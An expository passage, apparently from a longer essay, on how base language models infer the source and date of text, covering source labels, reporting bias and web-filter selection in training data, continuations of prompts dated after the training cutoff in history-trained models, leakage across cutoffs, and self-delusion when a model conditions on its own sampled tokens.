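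On the mixture account, the label saves the model from working out the source from the first few sentences. Gao and colleagues also found that they could steer the finished model by adding an address to the prompt. Wikipedia's address made harmful text less likely. An invented address that suggested a site for quiz experts improved answers to common-knowledge questions. The model had presumably never seen that site, so it must have used the words in the address as evidence about what kind of page would follow.

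Labels can also affect how much a model learns from a document. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned language models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the other did not. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags but no questions. The models made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag.

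The tags were meaningless strings, so the models must have learned their significance from the data. A base model might similarly learn that some outlets agree with other records more often than other outlets do. But the experiment used artificial definitions and a very clear difference in reliability, whereas in ordinary web text an outlet may be reliable about sport and unreliable about medicine.

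The labels that Hubinger and colleagues propose would include a date as well as a web address, so that users could request a document from a particular site and time. They suggest putting the label at a random point in each document, with the date and address in random order. A user could then insert the marker that opens a label after any passage, and the model's predictions for what follows would give its estimate of the passage's source and date. For the headline about banning rain, these predictions would show how much probability the model assigns to each outlet.

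Such a label is still only evidence about the source. Suppose a label names a serious newspaper, but one in 1,000 pages with that label is actually satire. If the headline about banning rain has a probability of 0.001 in the newspaper and 0.05 in satire, there is a 95% chance that the page is genuine. If its probability in the newspaper is only one in a million, and still 0.05 in satire, that chance drops to 2%. The label is therefore least effective when a user wants text that the named source is very unlikely to publish, which is also when the user needs it most.

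Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publicly commit to keeping every label in the training data accurate, so that the model assigns a low probability to errors. They think users could still put false labels in prompts, such as a future date, as long as the model predicts only how developers collect training data. A general inductor, which also predicts what people type into the model, would have to account for the chance that a label is invented.

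Even a correct label identifies only the source. If a user doesn't know whether the town newspaper or the daily gazette prints a complete record, they can't tell from the labels which paper's rate of rain to believe.

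## Reporting bias and selection in what the text records

To correct a newspaper's rate of rain, a reader would have to know what the newspaper leaves out. An event can drop out of a model's training data at four stages. People may not write about it, or their text may go unpublished or disappear. The crawler, the program that downloads web pages for the developer, may miss the text. Finally, the filters that clean the downloaded pages may remove it. An event's share of the training text is therefore proportional to

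how often it happens × P(someone writes about it) × P(the text survives) × P(the crawler collects it) × P(the filters keep it)

where each probability assumes that the text got through the earlier stages. The table follows a million imaginary train journeys.

| Stage | On time | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys made | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Someone writes about the journey | 900 | 5,000 | 85% |
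| The text stays online | 450 | 2,500 | 85% |
| The crawler collects it | 400 | 1,500 | 79% |
| The filters keep it | 360 | 900 | 71% |

Passengers are 50 times as likely to write about a late train as a punctual one. Half of what they write then disappears, but this affects both kinds of report equally, so the share about late trains stays the same. The crawler misses many complaints because they are on sites that block it, and the filters delete others because they contain swearing. These two losses happen to bring the share closer to the true rate of late trains, but in other cases such losses could make the error worse.

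### What people bother to write

Reporting bias comes from the first stage. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using word counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

They also compared mentions of crashes with the number of crashes in the United States in 2006. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

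| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

By this measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. The comparison is rough because the web pages also discuss crashes in other years and countries.

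Gordon and Van Durme suggest two main causes of reporting bias. People leave out what their readers already know, and they write about what interests them. A woman's pregnancy is worth mentioning, but a scratch on her arm usually isn't, even if scratches there are rarer. What people leave out can also depend on what they have just said. Readers assume that a Canadian was born in Canada, so writers mention a birthplace mainly when it was somewhere else, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". The bias also differs between genres, since sports pages and celebrity magazines exaggerate different things. Hardly anyone writes down very basic facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

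### What crawlers and filters leave out

The later stages are easier to measure because a developer can keep the text from before and after each step. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured these stages for C4, a collection of English web pages that researchers used to train the T5 models. C4 comes from a single snapshot of the web taken in April 2019.

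| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| After every filter except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After every filter | 365 million | 156 billion |

The first set of filters removed 86% of the tokens. One rule deleted every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Rows in tables and logs seldom end in a full stop, so this rule would probably have deleted most of them. Complete records are often kept as tables or logs, and a model would need such records to correct the bias in ordinary prose.

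The blocklist deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. It removed 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law and politics.

The blocklist also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so they are approximate. Only 0.07% of documents in the finished collection were in African American English. Given the 42% removal rate, the share before the blocklist was about 0.11%, so most of the scarcity must have come from earlier stages or from the program failing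 to recognise the dialect outside tweets.

Location and date affected selection as well. In a sample of C4's pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although tens of millions of people in each country speak English. A page can be hosted far from its author, so these figures are a rough guide to where the authors were. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019.

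Later collections had similar problems. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million websites and reports that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. For *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), the developers chose thresholds that would catch as many harmful sites as possible, knowing that they would also block many harmless ones. Both groups also removed Wikipedia from the web pages they collected, so that developers could add it from a separate source. How often a model trains on Wikipedia then depends on the mixture its developer chooses, not on Wikipedia's share of the web.

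### Murder, bananas and early language models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested three early models, GPT-2 and the fill-in-the-blank models BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the probabilities the models gave to actions, in prompts such as "The person is ___", with estimates of how often people do those things. BERT's most probable word was "killed", at 7.5%. All three models were further from these estimates than simple word counts from the web were. The KL divergence was 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

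The errors seemed to reflect the training data. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia's many articles about dead people, overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the web, overestimated how common murders and arrests are.

Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias in their training data. But their word counts came from a different collection of text, which may explain part of the difference between the counts and the models' predictions. The models also predict only the next word of a document, and even a perfect predictor of text would give "murder" a much higher probability than "breathing" for this prompt.

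Asking what is normal is a better test. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, then gave models prompts such as "Most bananas are ___". In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because people expect bananas to be yellow. The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.63 with such counts, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements.

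Larger models did much better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos et al., 2022) repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. After seeing five example questions with answers, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% and Google's PaLM reached 81%. The earlier models had all scored below 44%, so the finding that models just repeat the bias in text was partly a result of testing small models.

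### Models that also see images

Photographs record many things that people don't bother to write. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They trained a small network to predict an object's colours from each model's internal representation of the object's name. The predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.64 for CLIP, and at 0.54 and 0.55 for the best text-only models.

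Captions have their own reporting bias, though. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, describe where things are relative to each other. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. Given four descriptions of two objects' positions, CLIP models trained on LAION chose the right one 26% to 31% of the time, where chance is 25%. They did worse than chance on captions containing "not", and tended to ignore the word. Larger models and more data helped with counting but hardly at all with positions or negation.

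Colour may be an unusually easy case. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" share no such visible feature.

To test whether the caption writers were the cause, the researchers asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an existing dataset, 2% of captions used negation and 2% described what happened before or after. When the researchers asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Since the photographs were the same, people had been leaving out information they could easily have given.

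Some later models do well on positions but still struggle with negation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92% on positions and 22% on negation, and its o1 scored 98% and 65%. Both models are now old, and OpenAI doesn't publish their training data, so we can't tell how it overcame the problem with positions.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tested five open models that had further training after pretraining. The models were less likely to complete a prompt correctly when its words created a stronger expectation, and that expectation could outweigh what the image showed. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that models named colours differently depending on the object. People's perception of colour depends on the object too, so reporting bias may explain only part of this.

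### Absorbed bias or a separate filter

A model that absorbs the bias stores only the frequency in text, like the predictor that stored 0.69 for the newspaper. A model could instead store the real rate and the filter separately.

Story continuations can't distinguish these cases, since either model should make the train late in 71% of passengers' anecdotes. Asking directly what share of trains are late is a better test. But as with the question about rainy days, an answer of 71% might only mean that the model is predicting a misinformed writer. An answer of 10% would show that the model can separate the real rate from the rate in anecdotes, but the model might have learned that figure from an official report without representing the filter.

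A stronger test would use a railway line for which no text gives the answer. Suppose we train a model on anecdotes and complete logs from many lines, but only on anecdotes from one new line. In the table, 0.9% of late journeys and 0.04% of punctual ones reach the training data, a ratio of 22.5. If half the anecdotes from the new line are about late trains, and its passengers have the same reporting habits as those on other lines, the true odds of a late train are 1 to 22.5, or a probability of about 4%. A model that has learned that the lines share a filter should predict 4% when it begins the new line's log, while a model with a separate figure for every record has no basis for that prediction and might use the 10% average of the other logs.

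None of the studies in this section ran that test. The closest result for base models comes from Liu and colleagues' colour experiment, which varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. The table covers all 521 objects.

| Model and prompt | Typical colour correct | Correlation with people's judgements | Correlation with counts in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples | 55.5% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
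| GPT-3, five examples | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM, no examples | 42.6% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| PaLM, five examples | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Without examples, even these large models followed the counts more closely than people's judgements, but with five examples they followed the judgements more closely. Examples about other objects don't reveal the colour of a banana, so the models must already have stored information about typical colours that the first prompt didn't fully bring out. This is evidence against complete absorption of the reporting bias, and it is consistent with a model inferring from the examples that it is reading a list of correct answers.

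But the result doesn't show that the models represent a filter, because a model of strings could also produce it. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have memorised longer passages that describe an object's usual colour. The models may also have learned that writers seldom put an unusual colour after "most".

Other results suggest that models partly absorb reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models distinguish likely events from impossible ones better than from unlikely ones, possibly because people write so much about unlikely events. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) asked models directly about population density and other measurable facts. The models ranked many regions correctly but consistently ranked locations in Africa and India too low on population density. They may have judged population partly by the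 amount of text about a place, but the study didn't test this.

Several recent experiments compared the probabilities a model gives with the outcomes it generates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured the error on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The error was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt, when researchers asked for one sample at a time, but 0.03 when they asked for a description of the whole distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, report the same mismatch and say that better prompts only partly reduce it. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar gap for coin tosses and survey answers.

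In the two 2026 studies, the models had further training as assistants, and the distributions were unrelated to what people leave out of their writing. The studies still matter for designing a test, because a model's anecdotes and its stated rate could differ due to bad sampling, even if it has learned nothing about passengers' habits. Researchers would also need to test events that people report in their true proportions, where a separate filter would cause no difference.

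### When text is enough to recover the real rate

For the railway, the frequencies in the training data satisfy

odds of late in the text = odds of late in the world × (chance of recording a late train / chance of recording a punctual one)

A model can learn the left-hand side by counting, but to calculate the real odds it also needs the ratio in brackets, just as it would need to know the newspaper's reporting habits to calculate how often it rains. Official statistics can give the real odds directly. A study of why passengers complain could supply the ratio, as could an audit of a web filter, if it were in the training data.

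A sentence can show what is normal by mentioning an exception or taking the normal case for granted, but it rarely gives a number. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break.

Shwartz and Choi tried to use this idea to help models choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They also had the models score sentences in which the expected effect surprisingly failed to happen. Accuracy fell for four of the five models. One mistake was rating it plausible that a cook had run out of onions "yet, for some reason", the cook's eyes did not water. The models connected onions with watering eyes but gave too little weight to "not". These models were small by current standards, so larger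 ones might do better.

A model could also estimate the real rate by comparing incomplete records, even if none of them states it. Suppose two newspapers choose independently which road accidents to report. The first reports 60 motorcycle crashes, the second reports 40, and 24 crashes appear in both. The second paper covered 24 of the first paper's 60, or 40%. If it covered 40% of all motorcycle crashes, there were 100. Now suppose the papers also report 60 and 40 car crashes, but only 4 appear in both. The same calculation gives 600. The overlap implies that car crashes are six times as common as motorcycle crashes, even though each paper reports the same number of both.

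This method works only if the two newspapers choose independently which crashes to report. If both prefer fatal crashes, their reports will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires enough detail to tell when two stories describe the same crash, and a filter that deletes duplicate stories could remove that evidence.

None of these methods can recover information that leaves no trace in any text, such as whether it rained or sleeted when the newspaper prints "wet" for both. Someone would have to collect new records, as Kamath and colleagues did by asking people to describe what they would normally leave out.

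## How models continue prompts unlike any training document

Events that happen after a developer stops collecting text also leave no trace in the training data, but a user can still write a prompt about them. Suppose someone gives a base model the top of the town newspaper's front page, with the date 12 March 2050 and the headline "River runs dry". No training document begins this way, so the training loss puts almost no limit on the continuation. The model might do any of the following:

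- Fall back on an average answer, and print the sort of news that usually follows such a headline, whatever the date.
- Treat the page as fiction or a joke, and continue with a story set in 2050.
- Treat the page as a prompt that someone wrote for a language model, and continue with more instructions.
- Infer an unusual world in which the page is real, and predict what the newspaper would print there.

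One model can give some probability to each of these, and the mixture can change from prompt to prompt.

### Falling back on an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that neural networks' answers to unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant, rather than being erratic and overconfident as many researchers had assumed. The constant is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. If 60% of the training photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, that guess is 60% cat and 40% dog, and a badly blurred photograph should push the network's answer towards it.

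Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to tell those inputs from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the networks' answers came to the constant guess. They attribute this to the way each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. In their account, unfamiliar inputs match the weights poorly, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate. The pattern has exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool a network, and the researchers can't yet say exactly when it holds.

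Nearly all of their data were images, and the one network they tested on text classified documents rather than continuing them. For a base model, the constant guess would be the overall frequency of each token, so a complete fallback would produce a jumble of commas and common words. The front page from 2050 is probably not strange enough for that, because everything on it except the date is ordinary. A partial fallback seems more likely: the date would have little effect, and the model would continue the page as it would one from last year.

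Kang, Wallace and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions, some of which required facts the model didn't have. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over the letters A to D, while those to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% each for B and C.

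Another version of the experiment used trivia questions. When every unfamiliar training question had the answer "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often the less familiar a new question was. When the training data had the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them regardless of familiarity, the model's use of that answer didn't depend on familiarity either.

So these models fell back on an average of the unfamiliar training examples, not of all the training examples. Kang and colleagues explain that a model that can't learn the individual answers can still lower its loss by learning what they have in common. The experiments concern fine-tuning, but the same reasoning should apply to pretraining. A base model that can't memorize facts about thousands of obscure people can still learn what their biographies are like, and it will write a similar one for a name it has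 never seen.

### Text that looks like a prompt

People publish prompts on the web along with the text language models produced from them, so recent training data contain many examples of both. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a sufficiently strange text may be more likely to be a prompt than a record of a real event.

Suppose one training page in 10,000 is a published prompt, and one such prompt in 100 is an invented news page with a future date. Suppose that only one in 100,000 of the other pages has such a date. The odds that the page from 2050 is a prompt are then about

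(0.0001 × 0.01) / 0.00001 = 0.1

or a probability of 9%. If published prompts became ten times as common, the probability would rise to about 50%. A model that settles on this explanation may try to predict what the user would have typed next, which is rarely what the user wants.

One remedy is to write prompts that a model can't distinguish from genuine pages. A developer could train a second model to detect prompts and use only those it fails to detect. The user could also leave out details that are impossible to fake. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that either would be enough, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a genuine page from 2050 might contain the prime factors of a very large number that no user today could factor.

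Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the same text had appeared in its training data. They are quite uncertain whether training would produce such a model, which depends on inductive biases. Even this model could go wrong if its training data include collections of prompts, because the page from 2050 might be most likely to appear in one of them. Developers could try to remove these collections. They have a commercial reason to solve the problem anyway, because a model that only lengthens its prompts is nearly useless.

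### The future or a counterfactual present

Dates are convenient for testing these possibilities because a researcher can change only the year in a prompt. In the informal trials described earlier, text-davinci-002 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic if they were dated after 2022. Hubinger and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when instructed to write a text from the future. They had planned to include an example in which a future date improved the model's answer, but dropped it after further trials left them unconvinced that the effect was real.

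Their guess that current models mostly continue a counterfactual present is based on observations like these, but the evidence is weak because the models had further training after pretraining, and judging whether an article is authentic is a different task from continuing it.

Old print suggests what a model can learn about future dates from documents of its own period. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched a large collection of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 for pages that came from later years. Some pages that mentioned later years did belong to the period. A 1908 loan had repayments scheduled until 1968, a 1911 canal act included estimates starting in 1923, and a 1905 comic sketch was set in 1953. A model trained on such text has therefore seen future years in schedules, projections and jokes, but never in news reports of past events.

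If a prompt presents a result far beyond present knowledge as real, and a model continues it as text from a counterfactual present, something in that present has to explain the result. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a fairly harmless explanation, which is that other parts of the imagined present also differ, so the relevant field is further along. That could make the model less likely to attribute the result to an advanced AI.

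Developers could try to train a model that does predict the future. Labeling the training documents with dates might help. Developers could also feed the documents to the model in chronological order, so that it always predicts text from slightly later than anything it has seen. Hubinger and colleagues note that this training would usually involve only very short steps forward in time, and a model that has learned to predict tomorrow's newspaper may not be able to predict the newspaper of 2050.

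### Language models with old training data

Nobody can check a prediction about 2050 yet. Researchers could ask for predictions about dates that have passed, but a modern model's training data already contain the outcomes, and telling the model to ignore them works poorly. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) told a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 to act as if its knowledge ended in a certain year. They then asked whether a named war, battle or other event had ever occurred, using only events that the model could date correctly. When the cutoff was the year of the event, the model gave the required answer of "no" only 67% of the time. A better prompt, which made the model restate its cutoff and recall relevant earlier facts, raised this to 91%.

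The knowledge cutoffs that companies publish for their models are not exact either. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally answered that it had no information about any meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit.

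A history language model avoids much of this difficulty because its developers train it from scratch on text from before a chosen date. The table lists four such models from 2026.

| Model | Language | Intended end of the training text | Parameters | Size of the text collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
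| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | Polish | 1918 | 349 million | 3.1 billion words |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

There are several others, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London text from 1800 to 1875.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives two examples of how the base model continues a prompt that goes beyond its training data. One prompt listed the reign names of the Qing emperors in order up to Daoguang, who ruled in 1840. The next reign name was Xianfeng, from 1851, which nobody in 1840 could have known. The model instead gave two reign names from the end of the previous dynasty and then returned to the early Qing. The other prompt began to explain "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train. The model wrote that the carriage gets its name from having the force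 of fire. In both cases the model reused something familiar, either old reign names or the ordinary meaning of the characters. Liu chose these two examples from fourteen prompts as illustrations.

The chat version of talkie has produced longer descriptions of the future. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks…* quotes an answer in which railways cross Europe and steamships connect London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already took about five. When asked about a second world war, talkie predicted that none would come because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it also listed several places where fighting might start. A user quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* got a different answer, which predicted a world war in 1936 and that the sun would stop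 shining by 1999.

These answers resemble what various writers of the period might have said about the future, which fits a counterfactual present. But the chat version was trained further, partly with a modern Claude model judging its answers, so it is an imperfect guide to the base model. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a news report in Ukrainian, co-creator David Duvenaud says that talkie doesn't know what a language model is. A model without that concept can hardly treat a text as a prompt for a language model, so history models are useful for separating that explanation from the others.

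### Measuring surprise

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising each one was to talkie. Surprise here means the loss on the description, expressed in bits per byte:

bits per byte = Σ log₂ 1/q(token | text so far) / number of bytes

The sum runs over the tokens of the description. A byte is a unit of computer storage that holds one ordinary English letter. Dividing by the number of bytes rather than tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable.

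Small differences on this scale correspond to large differences in probability. For a 100-byte description, a score of 1.0 means a total loss of 100 bits, and a score of 1.2 means 120 bits. The description with the 1.2 score is about a million times less probable under the model.

Averaged by decade, talkie's surprise rises after its cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The curve covers only talkie, so it alone can't rule out that journalists describe the 1960s in a way that is harder for any model to predict. Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design on modern web text, but they used it to compare scores on tests of language, arithmetic, knowledge and programming.

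In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) added a modern model to the comparison, Llama 3.1 8B with further training. They gave it, TypewriterLM and other history models 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. The history models' surprise began to rise shortly before their cutoffs and was higher afterwards. Llama's surprise stayed fairly flat across the three centuries, falling slightly towards the present. Llama's training data probably covered all the events, which suggests that the rise comes from gaps in the history models' data.

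Liu used a single historical work, which reduces the differences in style between periods. The work, compiled between 1914 and 1927 from older records, narrates the Qing dynasty year by year. Liu divided Lüshi-1840's bits per character by those of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38. For four other modern models, the factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

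But the rise was gradual and had begun by the 1820s. Liu traces this to the court chronicles that make up much of the Qing material in the training data. They stop in 1820 because officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. To test this explanation, Liu trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their data included later court records and some other late books. Adding these texts enlarged the data by only 2.7% but reduced the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' results were nearly equal for every decade through the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added chronicles begin.

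Liu concludes that the measurement shows how much of each year's record was in the training data, and that a curve's shape can't establish a model's cutoff. An unrelated model with no known cutoff produced a similarly shaped curve.

### Leakage across the cutoff

A history model's apparent foresight may come from later text that was left in its training data by mistake. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

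Leaks have many sources, such as a library's wrong date for a book, or an introduction or footnotes that a later editor added to an old text. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals. The library's records gave the year each series began, so a volume from the 1960s could have a Victorian date.

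The problem was worse for Chinese books, because the collections that Liu used give no publication dates. Liu initially dated many books by the first dynasty mentioned in their opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. At the end of the list of reign names, the resulting model gave the correct next character the highest probability. The model had learned the name from later books, but the result would have looked like a successful prediction of an event eleven years after the intended cutoff. In the corrected model, that character ranked 203rd.

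Surprise curves are poor at detecting leaks. A few leaked pages barely change an average over thousands of events, and Liu's curves did not reveal the late material that a separate search found in Lüshi-1840's data. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models to explain events and give their dates. Under the strict standard, which required the right year, no model correctly answered more than 0.1% of the questions about events after its cutoff. Under a looser standard, the highest figure was 0.9%, for talkie's chat version.

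Those low figures are only limited evidence against leakage. On the strict standard, the chat version of talkie answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's best version answered only 6.2%. A model that recalls so little about events before its cutoff would also fail to recall most of what had leaked from after it.

### What rising surprise shows

The curves are good evidence that a history model's training data contain little about later events. They are weaker evidence about the events themselves, because descriptions of later events also use later words. Kocur put words from before and after 1918 into matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. A report of a moon landing may therefore have a high loss partly because "astronaut" was a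 rare word in 1930.

Style also affects how well a model predicts text about events missing from its training data. Liu compared two small models, one trained with Qing dynasty books up to 1840 and one without any Qing books. Neither model's data covered events after 1840, but on text about those events, the surprise of the model without Qing books was 17% higher. The other model could not have learned about the events from its Qing books, but it had learned the prose style of Qing officials.

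Even without these effects, the curve would not show whether a model predicts a future or continues the present. A model that continues 1930 would give a moon landing low probability because no newspaper of 1930 reports one. A model that makes real forecasts would also give it low probability, because it has to spread its probability over a huge number of possible futures, and that number grows with distance from the cutoff. Both should therefore predict text from 1969 less well than text from 1929. Both could also produce the plateau. At some distance the forecasting model has little useful information left, and for the model that continues 1930, the world of 1990 may differ no more from the text of 1930 than the world of 1965 does.

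Another problem with the test is that Luo and colleagues put the year after the description, so the model has no date to go by when it predicts the description. The score for the description therefore shows how probable its words are for an event at an unstated time, rather than for one in 1969.

Modern assistants can make some real forecasts when asked. Researchers score these with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Two 2026 papers disagree about how much a model's training cutoff matters. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that the models' average score worsened from 0.11 on questions resolved before their cutoffs to 0.24 on later ones, while human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that the Claude models' scores changed by less than 0.03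 at the cutoff, and that the effect was mainly limited to prominent events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.19 on later events, somewhat better than a forecast from base rates alone.

A model can therefore have some ability to forecast, but that doesn't show that a base model uses it to continue a page with a future date. These assistants had further training and were asked directly for forecasts. A base model might have the same information and still predict a present-day writer's idea of 2050.

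A closer test would put the date first and score each description twice, once after its real date and once after a date before the cutoff. If the model predicts a real future, the later date should make routine consequences of the present more probable. For example, a forecaster trained on Polish text up to 1918 should give a fair probability to a 1968 newspaper reporting the final payment on the 1908 loan, even though two wars might have cancelled the debt. A model that continues the present should be more likely to fill that newspaper with what humorists of its own period imagined.

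## When a model reads its own output

When a base model generates a page, the text it reads doesn't mark which tokens came from the user and which the model sampled. Each token it samples therefore becomes evidence about the source of the text, just as the word "welcome" shifted the odds towards the farmer in the letters about rain.

The shift was harmless in the letters because the farmer existed only in the generated text, so sampling could determine who was writing. If an ideal predictor samples tokens one at a time and conditions on each, it produces whole documents with exactly the probabilities they have in the training distribution. The shift causes problems when the text concerns something sampling can't determine, and the world or a user then supplies the next part.

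### A guess that turns into evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model chooses the box. It draws box 1 at random, but in its records, only people who knew that the prize was in box 1 ever opened that box. Bayes' rule then gives

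P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time there is a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Something similar could happen if a user asks a base model whether it rained in the town yesterday. People who write "Yes, it rained" have usually seen the rain. Once the model has sampled "Yes", even with no evidence of rain, the most likely continuation is what an eyewitness would write, which could include a description of the puddles.

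Their remedy is to treat the model's own choices as interventions, written do(a). An intervention sets a value from outside, so it carries no information about whatever would normally have caused that value. If θ is the arrangement of the boxes, a the choice and o what the box contained, the two ways of updating are

choice as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

choice as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

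The second line leaves out P(a | θ), which applies only if the chooser knew where the prize was. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having picked that box.

Under the first rule, a model's own choices can outweigh real evidence over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to play machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given rival, by six. The loss divides those odds by only three, so they double even though the model lost.

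| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is the best, choices as evidence | Probability that it is the best, choices as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
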